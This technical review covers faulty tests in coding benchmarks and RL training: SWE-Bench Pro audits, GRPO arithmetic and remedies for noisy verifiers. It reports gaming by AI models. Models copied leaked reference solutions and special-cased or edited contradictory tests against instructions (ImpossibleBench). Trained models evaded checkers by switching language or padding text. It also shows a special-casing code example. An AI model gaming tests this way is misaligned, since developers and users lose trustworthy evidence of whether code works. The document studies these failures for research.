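Datacurve, the company behind a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, tried to count rejected patches instead of defective tasks. According to VentureBeat, it drew 30 random tasks each from SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE, had ten model configurations attempt each task three times, and used a language model to judge whether the patches worked. SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected correct patches 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE. These figures are closer to a measure of how often tests reject correct code than anything in OpenAI's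 audits, but they depend on the language model's judgments being right, cover only 30 tasks per benchmark, and come from a company with an interest in the result.

| Review of SWE-Bench Pro | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | tasks broken in any way | 27.4% |
| OpenAI's engineers | tasks broken in any way | 34.1% |
| Independent reviewer | unsolvable tasks | 15–24% |
| Aggarwal and Hu's models | tasks with over-specific tests | 35% |
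| Datacurve | correct patches rejected | 24% |

These figures are hard to reconcile further because OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task for either of the 2026 audits. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, criticises this and proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, any hidden requirements, its checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on the cleaner tasks. OpenAI did release the individual annotations from its 2024 campaign, which allowed Aggarwal and Hu to test their method on them two years later without hiring anyone.

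### An 80.3% score with 30% of tasks broken

By the time of the July audit, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks rejected every correct fix, no honest solver could score more than 70%. The best model must therefore have passed some broken tasks, and simple counting shows how many at the least:

| | Agents' count | Engineers' count |
|---|---|---|
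| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Tasks passed at 80.3% | 587 | 587 |
| Fewest passes on broken tasks | 56 | 105 |
| Broken tasks with mainly weak tests | 30 | 69 |
| Fewest passes on the other broken tasks | 26 | 36 |
| Lowest possible score on sound tasks | 72.9% | 70.1% |

The fourth row assumes that the model solved every sound task, and the last row assumes that it passed every broken one. Its real score on the sound tasks could be anywhere from about 70% to 100%.

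Weak tests explain only some of the passes on broken tasks. At least 26 to 36 passes came from tasks that were supposed to be unfair to correct solutions. A test that is unfair to some correct solutions can still accept others, so a model's solution may have happened to match what the test required. The model may also have memorized the original fix.

A model may also have looked up the answer. Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied answers from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder.

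Strict tests can lower a model's score, while weak tests and copying can raise it, so the 80.3% is neither a lower nor an upper limit on ability. Two models could also get the same score on different tasks, one by solving sound tasks and the other by passing broken ones. An outsider can't tell them apart without a verdict on whether each task is sound.

### Corrected versions

Scale AI, which developed SWE-Bench Pro, and Reflection AI published the most detailed reply to the audits in October 2026. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642. In the final round, automated audits flagged 200 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours examining every flag, or about two hours per task. They decided that the flags on 45 tasks were mistaken. More than half of these mistaken flags were for instructions that supposedly gave away the solution.

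On 228 of the repaired tasks, the main problem was the grading set-up or the environment rather than what the tests required. For example, some graders ran a project's entire test suite and failed patches when the machine ran out of memory. Dan and colleagues discarded another 16 tasks because the list of required tests named a whole file, so one unrelated or flaky test in it could fail a correct patch. OpenAI's four categories don't include such faults, and a reviewer who reads only the description and the tests would not find them.

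In the new version, the reference solution passes every task and an empty patch fails every task. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4%, or all but four, so only on those four could the tests be rejecting every correct solution it writes. But the researchers had used its failures to find tasks to repair or discard, so its score is a biased check on the new version. Claude Fable 5.1, which they had not used for this, solves 99.1%. That is stronger evidence, although models from the same company may write similar fixes and remember the same ones. The cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 solves 87.2%, and nobody has established how many of its 82 failures were due to incorrect code.

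A separate project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, started from 119 tasks with publicly reported problems and revised 102 of them, 75 because their tests were too narrow. It checked the revisions by running models on them, whereas Dan and colleagues had an engineer write a new fix from the revised text. After SWE-Bench Pro Verified blocked access to leaked solutions, 186 of one model's passes became failures, and only 15 of its failures became passes.

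Evaluators can select tasks from the older benchmark themselves. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports results on the 484 of 500 tasks that its staff could validate on their own machines. That selection removes tasks with environment problems but doesn't address over-specific tests. Since Aggarwal and Hu have released their data, an evaluator could also report a second score on the 383 tasks left after removing those that both of their models flagged.

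## What a model learns when correct code is rejected

A benchmark test that rejects correct code lowers a model's score but doesn't change the model. When the same test is used in training, it also determines which kinds of program the model will write more often. The damage depends mostly on whether the test rejects correct programs at random or repeatedly rejects the same kind, and on whether the model can find another correct program that passes.

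### One group of eight programs

Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, Gupta and Joshi give this formula for how GRPO scores a rollout:

```
A = (r − mean) / std
```

Here *r* is the rollout's reward, *A* is its advantage, and the mean and standard deviation (std) come from the whole group of rollouts on the same task. Training makes a program more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the effect is stronger the further the advantage is from zero.

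Suppose a model writes eight programs for a task, and four of them are wrong. The other four are correct, but an over-specific test rejects three of them for their design, perhaps because they divide the work among functions differently from the reference solution. Only one program gets a reward of 1, so the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or 0.33:

| Programs | Advantage with a fair test | Advantage with the over-specific test |
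|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, accepted | +1 | +2.65 |
| 3 correct, rejected for their design | +1 | −0.38 |
| 4 wrong | −1 | −0.38 |

With the over-specific test, training discourages the three correct programs as strongly as the four wrong ones, and it discourages the wrong ones less than half as strongly as it should. It also gives a very large boost to one program, which differs from the three rejected ones only in that it resembles the reference solution.

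If the test rejects all four correct programs, every reward in the group is 0. The mean is then 0 as well, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens often even when a test accepts some correct designs. If half of a model's programs are correct and the test accepts a quarter of those, each program has a one in eight chance of passing, and 34% of groups of eight programs contain no pass. With a test that accepts every correct program, only 0.4% of groups would contain no pass.

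### The factor J

Over a training run, tests reject some correct programs and accept some wrong ones. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens if these errors are random, so that every correct program is equally likely to be rejected, however it is written, and every wrong program is equally likely to be accepted.

Let *R* be the false-rejection rate and *F* the false-acceptance rate. A correct program then earns an average reward of 1 − *R*, and a wrong one earns *F*. In a large group, the mean and standard deviation are practically the same for every program:

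```
average A of correct programs  =  ((1 − R) − mean) / std
average A of wrong programs    =  (F − mean) / std
difference                     =  (1 − R − F) / std  =  J / std
```

The mean cancels out and leaves J = 1 − *F* − *R*, which statisticians call Youden's index. J is the share of correct programs that pass minus the share of wrong programs that pass. If tests reject 30% of correct programs and accept 10% of wrong ones, J is 0.6.

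Now let *p* be the probability that the model writes a wrong program for a given task. In the simplest version of the theory, with one kind of correct program and one kind of wrong one, *p* changes like this:

```
change in p per step  =  −η × (J / std) × p² × (1 − p)²
```

The Greek letter η (eta) stands for the size of each training step. One factor of *p*(1 − *p*) is there because training needs both correct and wrong programs to compare. The other is there because probabilities close to 0 or 1 move slowly. Everything in the formula except J and the minus sign is positive, so the sign of J decides which way training goes:

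- **J above 0:** wrong programs become rarer, and the model improves.
- **J equal to 0:** a pass is equally likely for correct and wrong programs, so there is no systematic change.
- **J below 0:** wrong programs pass more often than correct ones, and the model gets worse.

False rejections can't make J negative by themselves. If the tests never accept a wrong program, J is 1 − *R*, which stays above 0 until the tests reject every correct program. But false acceptances also lower J. If the tests accept 30% of wrong programs, J reaches 0 and learning stops once they reject 70% of correct ones.

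As long as J is positive, the theory says that random errors change how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. At a J of 0.5, for instance, Rad and colleagues expect training to need about twice as many steps. (Their equation for the change of speed has 1/J where it should have J, but the example is right.)

### Slower progress near the end

False rejections do more harm late in training, when most of the model's programs are correct. Suppose the tests accept no wrong programs but reject 10% of correct ones at random. When half the model's programs are correct, these rejections shrink the difference in advantage between correct and wrong programs from 2.0 to 1.8. When 99% are correct, they shrink it from 10 to 2.9.

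Without false rejections, almost every reward in the group is now 1, so the standard deviation is tiny and a rare wrong program gets a very negative advantage. False rejections scatter zeros among the correct programs, and the wrong program is then just one zero among many. Putting the standard deviation for small *p* into the formula shows what this does to the remaining errors after *t* steps:

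```
no false rejections:    std ≈ √(J × p)        p shrinks in proportion to 1/t²
some false rejections:  std ≈ √(R × (1 − R))  p shrinks in proportion to 1/t
```

Cutting the remaining errors to a hundredth takes about ten times as many steps in the first case and a hundred times as many in the second.

This result assumes very large groups, though. In a group of eight, a single zero among seven ones has an advantage of −2.65, the lowest possible. At 99% correct, the 10% false-rejection rate shrinks the average difference only from 2.6 to 2.1. Real training runs, which often use eight rollouts per task, should therefore lose much less speed at the end than the theory suggests.

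### Training with randomly altered verdicts

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, using 10,239 Python problems with unit tests. They treated the test results as correct, then changed some at random before computing the rewards. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps, with eight rollouts per problem. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

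| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the theory. Even when the grader rejected 70% of correct programs, the model made 40% of the progress it made with accurate verdicts. The runs were too short to show whether those with the inaccurate grader would eventually have caught up.

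At a J of 0.3, false rejections did less harm than false acceptances. Rad and colleagues say this supports their result about late training, but that result predicts slower learning with false rejections, and a model that solves 16% of problems is far from the late stage. The standard deviation is a better explanation. Early on, few programs pass a grader that rejects most correct ones, so each pass gets a larger advantage. If every problem were equally hard for the model, the average difference in advantage at the start, in groups of eight, would be 0.75 with the rejecting grader and 0.60 with the accepting one.

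Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, altered test results in a different way. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python tasks from the MBPP dataset, each with three unit tests, and evaluated it on 90 other tasks using the correct verdicts. The reward was the share of tests passed, minus a small penalty for answers with no code block.

In the main experiment, the researchers sometimes reversed every test result for a group of rollouts, so that passes became failures and vice versa. Training with unaltered results gave an average validation reward of 0.890. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered the reward by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two. The loss was much larger at 40% and above. These estimates are rough. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

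Reversing whole groups is an unusually mild kind of error, because it flips the sign of every advantage in the group at once. If this happens to one group in ten, the average effect is 0.9*A* − 0.1*A* = 0.8*A*, which still points in the right direction. An error in a single rollout is worse, because the model then sees a correct program ranked with the wrong ones. The results at a 10% error rate fit this explanation, although some settings had only two runs:

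| What the researchers reversed | Validation reward at the end | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.884 | 4 |
| whole groups | 0.883 | 6 |
| all tests of individual rollouts | 0.863 | 2 |
| individual test results | 0.852 | 2 |

An over-specific test also accepts some correct programs in a group and rejects others, so the lower two rows are more relevant. Even those results are probably too optimistic, because Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model attempted a task. A correct program that lost its reward in one pass through the data would usually get it in the next, whereas an over-specific test would reject it every time.

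Real test suites mostly make consistent errors rather than random ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that weak tests accept the same wrong program on every rollout, so the errors don't average out. A test that requires one function name is just as consistent in rejecting correct programs that use another. Flaky tests and overloaded machines produce errors closer to random noise, so the results above apply better to them.

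### Rejections that follow a pattern

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied checker errors that depend on what the model writes. They used arithmetic rather than code. The models added and subtracted several decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so the researchers always knew the right answer. With an accurate checker, two small models went from about 20% correct to about 90%.

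In one experiment, the checker rejected every correct answer that contained a symbol the models tended to use to start a displayed formula. Training was slower until the models stopped using the symbol. They then got useful rewards and reached nearly the same accuracy as with the accurate checker.

A more extreme checker rejected every correct answer written in English. At first, almost no correct answer got a reward, but both models eventually found a way around the rule. Qwen3-1.7B switched to Chinese, and OLMo3-7B added repetitive English words that made the language-detection software misclassify its answers. Accuracy then rose, though after a longer delay.

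So a very high false-rejection rate didn't stop the models from learning, because some correct answers still passed and the models could learn to produce more of them. If a checker rejects every answer in some domain, the model has no passing answers to learn from. Egashira and colleagues argue that training on that domain can then at best plateau, but they didn't test this.

False acceptances were more harmful than false rejections in the same study. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write something that looked like Python code, followed by an invented result, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

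False rejections in code may do more than delay learning. A model can change the language in which it does a sum without changing the calculation, but changing a program's design may mean giving up a good algorithm. Even in mathematics, models don't always make up the delay. Gupta and Joshi report that in the study of TinyV, a small model that rechecks rejected answers, training with the repaired verdicts ended 2.6 points higher.

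### Faulty tests in contest problems

AceReason-Nemotron excluded problems with several answers from its training data. It also tested the effect of adding faulty problems, including some whose test cases nobody could verify and others whose official solution failed the supplied tests. With these problems added, the model stopped improving on the evaluation set at a lower level than with clean data.

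To explain this, they hypothesize that the model gives up correct algorithms on the faulty problems and then fails sound problems that need the same algorithms. This fits GRPO's arithmetic if some correct programs on a problem pass and others fail. If the tests reject every correct program, though, most groups would provide no training signal, so they would waste time without discouraging any algorithm.

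The experiment doesn't isolate false rejections either. A test with a wrong expected output rejects correct programs, but it also accepts any program that makes the same mistake. Some of the unverified tests may also have been correct. When the developers ran a separate experiment with tests that were too weak, the score dropped suddenly in the middle of training.

### Training on repository tasks

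Gupta and Joshi concluded in October 2026 that training studies of agentic verification (studies of how grading errors affect agents that work on whole repositories) "do not yet exist". Their search covered work published up to September. At least two such studies have appeared since.

In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 17,861 tasks that had passed the usual check against the old code and the reference solution. An AI agent then compared each task's description, tests and reference solution, and tried its own patches. On 1,233 tasks, the tests required behaviour that was missing from the issue, so the agent rewrote the issue to include it. The researchers discarded another 4,028 tasks because the tests were too strict or checked the wrong thing. On 5,351 more, the tests were too loose, and the researchers worked on strengthening them.

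In their controlled comparisons, the same model did better on held-out benchmarks after training on the cleaned tasks. But the cleaning removed false acceptances as well as false rejections, so the gain can't be credited to either one.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating false rejections. It audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built the same way as SWE-bench. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, examined every check in the fail-to-pass tests. If either suspected a check was over-specific, AI agents wrote alternative fixes and ran the tests on them. A task counted as flawed only if the tests rejected a fix that followed the issue.

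By this standard, 55% of 2,001 tasks had tests that reject correct fixes, though the figure depends on the models' opinion of which fixes are reasonable. Two of the researchers examined 45 of the flagged requirements without knowing the verdicts. In 33 cases, both agreed that neither the issue nor the repository settled what was required.

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on 512 of the original tasks, using eight rollouts per group and three separate runs. Of these tasks, 142 were flawed in a way that the researchers couldn't or didn't repair. They fell into two groups with very different effects:

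| Flawed tasks | Share of training tasks | Share of the groups that gave a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 57 the model never solved before training | 11.1% | 0.9% |
| 85 it sometimes solved | 16.6% | 19.5% |

The flagged tasks that the model never solved contributed almost no training signal, as the formula predicts. The flagged tasks it sometimes solved supplied about a fifth of the total signal, or 12.2% counting only tasks that both language models considered flawed. Many of the failures on those tasks came from the flagged checks. On 20 of the tasks, the researchers could disable every flagged check and rerun the tests, and 30% of the failed attempts then passed.

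This has a practical consequence for a common way of cleaning training data, which is to drop every task that the model never solves. It removes 40% of the flawed tasks but only 4% of the groups in which those tasks give a signal. Zhang and colleagues tried it alongside a set of audited tasks of the same size and, before training, about the same difficulty as the original set:

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, version 2 |
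|---|---|---|
| none (before training) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |

The first column of scores leaves out 100 tasks that the researchers used to choose the best step in each run. On those 100, the model trained on the original tasks peaked at 52.5% after 30 steps and fell to 48.0% by step 80, when the model trained on the audited tasks scored 53.0%. The early peak looks like AceReason-Nemotron's early halt, although here the score also fell.

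The gains of 2.4 and 2.7 points from training on the audited tasks instead of the original ones are the best available evidence that false rejections harm a coding agent in training. But they come from three runs per task set with one fairly small model, and on each benchmark the weakest audited run scored no higher than the strongest original run. The audited set also contained more hard tasks that the model could eventually learn to solve, so Zhang and colleagues can't say how much of the gain came from those tasks and how much from removing misleading rewards.

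### Why some studies find little harm

The studies that found the least harm redrew their errors at random, so the model encountered each one only occasionally. The studies of AceReason-Nemotron and SWE-Gym used faulty tests that gave the same verdict on the same program every time. The errors in Egashira and colleagues' study were just as persistent, but a model could avoid them by changing only the form of its answer.

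They also measured success by whether the final number was right, so a model that answers English questions in Chinese counts as fully recovered, though someone who asked in English might disagree.

The size of the reward for a near miss matters too. Plesner and colleagues gave credit for each test passed, whereas the other code studies gave a reward only if every test passed. Take the earlier group of eight and suppose the suite has 40 tests. The wrong programs pass ten each, the three correct but rejected programs pass 39, and the accepted one passes all 40:

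| Programs | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, accepted | 1 | +1.05 |
| 3 correct, failing one bad test | 0.975 | +0.98 |
| 4 wrong | 0.25 | −1.00 |

These advantages are almost the same as with a fair test. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that partial credit improved training on contest problems, and helped more when the researchers hadn't filtered out invalid tests.

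Partial credit works less well once the model becomes good at a task. If all eight programs are correct and four of them fail the one bad test, the rewards are 1 and 0.975, but dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns them into advantages of +1 and −1. The difference in advantages then comes entirely from the bad test. Partial credit also doesn't help when a missing function name prevents the whole test file from loading, as in the pylint task.

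### Habits a model may learn from strict tests

Rewarding a model for matching the reference solution may teach it to imitate that solution's style. Zhang and colleagues give an example from the data library pandas, where the task was to warn users that a certain kind of input would soon stop working. The issue gave no text for the warning, but the test required the developers' exact words. All eight rollouts in the group added a warning. The two that reproduced the developers' sentence passed and got an advantage of +1.73. The other six got −0.58, although four of them failed only because of the wording.

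A model that remembers the original text has an advantage in such a group, so training may reward recall more than programming. The researchers measured only the reward, and nobody has checked whether the trained model then imitated the original wording in projects it hadn't seen.

Strict tests could also teach a model to guess at unstated requirements. One task, for the library moto, had a test that required a second function besides the one described in the issue. Of 40 attempts, 30 implemented what the issue described and received no reward. The only attempt that passed had gone beyond the issue, and because the other seven attempts in its group failed, its advantage was +2.65. If this happened on many tasks, the model might start adding features that users never requested. This is an inference from how rewards work, and the behavior would be hard to notice on a benchmark whose tests also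 reward lucky guesses.

It is less clear whether models abandon correct algorithms. Egashira and colleagues found something similar when their models stopped using a rejected symbol and then stopped using English, but changing algorithms involves more than changing presentation. AceReason-Nemotron's developers suspected that their model had discarded useful algorithms, but they did not report which ones it used before and after training. A developer could test this by sampling programs before and after training, sorting them by algorithm, and checking whether the algorithms that bad tests reject have become rarer on tasks with good tests.

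The most worrying habit is to satisfy the test at the expense of the task. A model can do this by special-casing, which means writing code that recognises a test's input and returns whatever the test expects. Suppose a faulty test claims that 7 is not a prime number:

```
def is_prime(n):
    if n == 7:
        return False          # wrong, but the test demands it
    return n > 1 and all(n % d for d in range(2, n))
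```

This program fails the task and passes the test. A correct program does the opposite.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models pass tests that contradict the task description. They made these tests by changing ones from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, either altering one expected value or adding a second check that conflicted with the first. The models could read and edit the tests and had up to ten attempts. Their instructions were to follow the description, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass meant that the model had broken the instructions.

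GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered value and 54% of those with conflicting checks. It passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems with an altered value, so the behaviour depended heavily on the kind of task. On the SWE-bench tasks with an altered value, OpenAI's models mostly used special-casing, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. Some models used odder tricks, such as returning an object that compares equal to anything, or counting how often the test had called a function in order to return a different answer the second time.

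All the models in the study date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The study measured behaviour after training, so it doesn't show that faulty tests in training caused that behaviour. The GRPO formula makes that a plausible cause when the model can see the tests or their error messages. If a test contradicts the description, every program that follows the description gets 0, and the first rollout to special-case the test gets +2.65.

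Hiding the tests makes it harder for a model to write code for a particular test. Zhong and colleagues found that it reduced passes on the impossible tasks to almost zero. It also lowered scores on the original tasks, because the models could no longer use the tests to check their work. Letting models read the tests but not edit them kept scores on the original tasks up, but the models could still special-case the tests.

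Instructions also made a large difference. On LiveCodeBench problems with conflicting checks, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 92% under the loosest wording to 1% under the strictest. In another experiment, the models could stop and report that a task needed human attention. With this option, GPT-5's pass rate on the SWE-bench tasks with conflicting checks dropped from 54% to 9%, though it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

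An ordinary training run doesn't reward a model for reporting that a test is wrong. A rollout that correctly reports this and stops gets 0, while one that special-cases the test gets 1. Training on contradictory tests could therefore undo the instructed behaviour, unless the grader detects justified reports and either rewards them or leaves those rollouts unscored.

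## Deciding what to do with a suspect rejection

When a benchmark's grader seems to have rejected a correct program, someone can examine the saved program and regrade it later. In training, the model has usually learned from the verdict long before anyone could read the program, so the developers have to choose a remedy in advance and apply it automatically.

There are five main remedies:

| Remedy | How it works | Main cost | Risk of false acceptances |
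|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the test | change the test or the description until other correct programs pass | hours of skilled labour | the new test may be too loose |
| Drop the task | remove it from the score or the training data | sound tasks may go too | none on the dropped task |
| Leave the attempt out | ignore this rollout when updating the model | less to learn from | wrong programs may escape a penalty, but get no reward |
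| Ask for a second judgement | have a person or model recheck what the grader rejected | extra work for every rejection | the second judge may pass wrong programs |
| Correct the training signal | change how much passes and fails count, based on the error rate | a sample of rechecked verdicts | no verdict changes, but existing false acceptances may count for more |

Developers could also leave the errors in and train for longer, but this may not fully make up for them. In theory, random errors should only slow learning down. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this by training two small models on school mathematics with randomly altered verdicts. Even with many more rollouts per question, the models didn't catch up with those trained on accurate verdicts.

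### Leaving an attempt out

The earlier group of eight programs shows what three of these choices do to GRPO's advantages. One correct program passed, an over-specific test rejected three others, and four were wrong:

| Programs | As graded | Three suspects left out | Three suspects restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, accepted | +2.65 | +2.00 | +1 |
| 3 correct, rejected | −0.38 | 0 | +1 |
| 4 wrong | −0.38 | −0.50 | −1 |

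Leaving out programs whose rejections are suspect stops training from discouraging them, but training still favours the one program that resembles the reference solution. This is reasonable when the grader has clearly malfunctioned, for example because the container crashed.

Leaving out failed programs works less well as a blanket rule. If the developers leave out every program that times out, the model is penalized for wrong answers but not for timeouts, so training may make timeouts more common. If they leave out every failure, only passes remain and all the advantages are zero. Gupta and Joshi report that a related practice, leaving out answers that hit the length limit, helped when the limit was short but not when it was long.

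### A second judgement on rejected answers

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a small language model of the same name that rechecks mathematical answers rejected by a rule-based checker. The checker compares each answer with the reference, and any answer it accepts stays accepted. For each rejected answer, the model takes the question, the reference and the answer, and outputs "True" or "False". It can therefore remove false rejections but not add any.

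To find out how common the problem was, the researchers had a model answer more than 250,000 questions four times each. The checker rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two larger language models agreed that 87,000 of these rejected answers, or 38.5%, were correct, and a manual check of 200 found one mistake. The usual causes were differences in wording, formatting or notation. There were about a million answers in total, so the share of correct answers that the checker rejected was probably nearer 10%.

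Xu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 questions known to cause false rejections. With TinyV, its average score on four benchmarks was 54.46, compared with 51.82 using the rule alone, and training took only 6% longer. Nearly all of this gain came from one benchmark, which the researchers had assembled from questions with hard-to-check answers:

| Benchmark | Rule alone | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|
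| Hard-to-check answers | 58.64 | 68.68 |
| MATH | 72.40 | 73.40 |
| AMC | 44.58 | 43.37 |
| Olympiad | 31.65 | 32.40 |

On the other three benchmarks, the average rose by just 0.2 points, though the rule-based checker used to score them may have hidden some of the improvement. A second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 1.6 points on the same three.

The danger is that the second judge passes wrong answers, and Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has reported how often TinyV does this. How much it matters depends on how many rejections were mistaken in the first place. Suppose a judge restores 90% of the correct answers it sees and wrongly passes 5% of the others:

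| Correct answers among 1,000 rejections | Correct answers restored | Wrong answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| 385 | 347 | 31 |
| 50 | 45 | 48 |

In the second case, the judge makes more new mistakes than it corrects. It is worth reading about a hundred rejections to see which case applies before adding a second judge.

All of this evidence comes from mathematics, where the judge only has to decide whether two short answers mean the same thing. Judging a program is harder because its behaviour on every input matters. In the closest test on code that Gupta and Joshi describe, Plesner and colleagues used language models to judge programs during training. The trained model's best reward was 0.704 with a judge of 4 billion parameters and 0.871 with a judge of 30 billion. TinyV has 1.5 billion parameters, and a judge of that size may not be good enough for code.

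### Correcting for a known error rate

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) leave the verdicts unchanged but adjust how much each one counts. Their "forward correction" needs only the false-rejection rate, *R*, which they estimate during training by having a small language model recheck about 10% of the rejections.

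Suppose 700 answers pass and 600 fail. The small model rechecks 60 of the failures and finds 30 correct, which suggests that about 300 of the 600 were correct. If all 700 passing answers are correct, *R* is about 300 out of 1,000 correct answers, or 30%.

Training then needs weights that cancel out the false rejections on average. One suitable choice is:

```
pass:  +R        =  +0.3
fail:  −(1 − R)  =  −0.7
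```

Out of ten correct answers, seven pass and three fail, so their weights add up to 7 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.7 = 0. Ten wrong answers add up to −7. Training therefore shifts probability from wrong answers to correct ones. If the grader also accepts some wrong answers, the correct ones still average zero and the wrong ones average −J. That average is negative as long as J is positive, so the method doesn't need the false-acceptance rate.

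The cancellation works only if every correct answer runs the same risk of rejection. Now suppose that 70% of the correct programs for a task use one design and 30% use another, and that a test always rejects the second. The overall rate is still 30%, but the average weights are different:

| Program | Random rejections | Test rejects the second design |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, first design | 0 | +0.3 |
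| Correct, second design | 0 | −0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.7 |

In the last column, training discourages the second design as much as it discourages a wrong program. Knowing the overall rate doesn't help, because it doesn't identify which failures were mistaken.

Gupta and Joshi report that the correction raised a mathematics score from 20.4 to 31.2 when researchers made the checker reject certain answer formats. The gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers.

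Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested a harder case, in which half the reference answers in a mathematics dataset were wrong. The forward correction gave no consistent improvement over ordinary GRPO, even though they gave it the true error rates. Checking against a wrong reference rejects every correct answer to that question and rewards the same mistake each time. J is negative for those questions, but averaging it over the whole dataset hides this.

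They also tested it on code, using a dataset that asks models to turn questions into database queries. A query earned the reward if it returned the same results as the reference query. One researcher corrected the reference queries for 600 tasks and another checked each correction. Of the original queries, 372 (62%) were wrong. Models trained on the corrected tasks scored 5.1 to 16.3 points higher than models trained on the originals with the forward correction, and 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than models trained on the originals without it. Repairing the data therefore worked much better than adjusting the rewards, but it also removed false acceptances, not just false rejections.

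A "backward" correction uses both error rates to estimate what the reward should have been. With the false-acceptance rate *F* at 10% and *R* at 30%, J is 0.6:

```
corrected reward = (verdict − F) / J

pass:  (1 − 0.1) / 0.6  =  +1.50
fail:  (0 − 0.1) / 0.6  =  −0.17
```

The corrected rewards average 1 for correct programs and 0 for wrong ones. But GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the correction, so the advantages are the same as with the uncorrected rewards of 1 and 0. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) therefore replace that division or leave it out. They set aside 20% of the training data, with known labels, to estimate the error rates.

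Their code experiment raised one small model's accuracy from 9.01% to 10.50% and another's from 8.55% to 8.68%. The rewards came from a language model that scored the programs without running them and accepted 53% of wrong programs, so the results are weak evidence about tests that reject correct code.

### Dropping tasks that no model solves

Many developers drop any task that a strong model never solves, rather than decide whether each rejection was correct. Chen and colleagues did this for AceReason-Nemotron, removing contest problems that DeepSeek-R1 failed in all eight attempts. They filtered mathematics questions in a similar way, and people who looked at the ones the model kept failing found that many were ambiguous or had scanning errors.

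The filter is cheap, but it can't tell a broken task from a hard one. Suppose 50 tasks in a set of 1,000 reject every correct program. The number of sound tasks that go unsolved depends on the model:

| Sound tasks never solved | Broken tasks | Broken share of unsolved tasks | Hours of review per broken task found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 50 | 10% | 20 |
| 150 | 50 | 25% | 8 |
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 4 |
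| 10 | 50 | 83% | 2.4 |

With the weakest model, the filter discards nine sound tasks for every broken one, while with the strongest it discards one sound task for every five broken ones. The last column assumes that a person spends two hours on each unsolved task. Manual review therefore becomes more worthwhile as models improve, but the filter also becomes more accurate.

The number of attempts matters too. A model that solves a task 10% of the time will fail eight attempts in a row 43% of the time, but it will almost never fail 64 in a row.

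Losing hard tasks can hurt training. Chen and colleagues found that their model improved more when, late in its mathematics training, they removed the questions it already solved in more than 6 of 16 attempts. The filter also misses tests that reject only some valid designs, as the SWE-Gym study showed.

The filter also leaves a benchmark little room to show further progress, because some model has already solved every remaining task. Inspecting the unsolved tasks is better, with AI agents doing the first pass as in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro. Dropping unsolved tasks is easier to justify for training data, where tasks are often plentiful, provided the model used for filtering is much stronger than the one being trained.

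### What weak tests did in training

Several of these remedies make a grader more lenient, so it matters how much harm false acceptances do. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (July 2026) measured this on MBPP, which has about three tests per task, and an extended version, MBPP+, which adds about 105 more. The experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 tasks, five times with rewards from the original tests and five times with rewards from the additional ones, keeping everything else the same.

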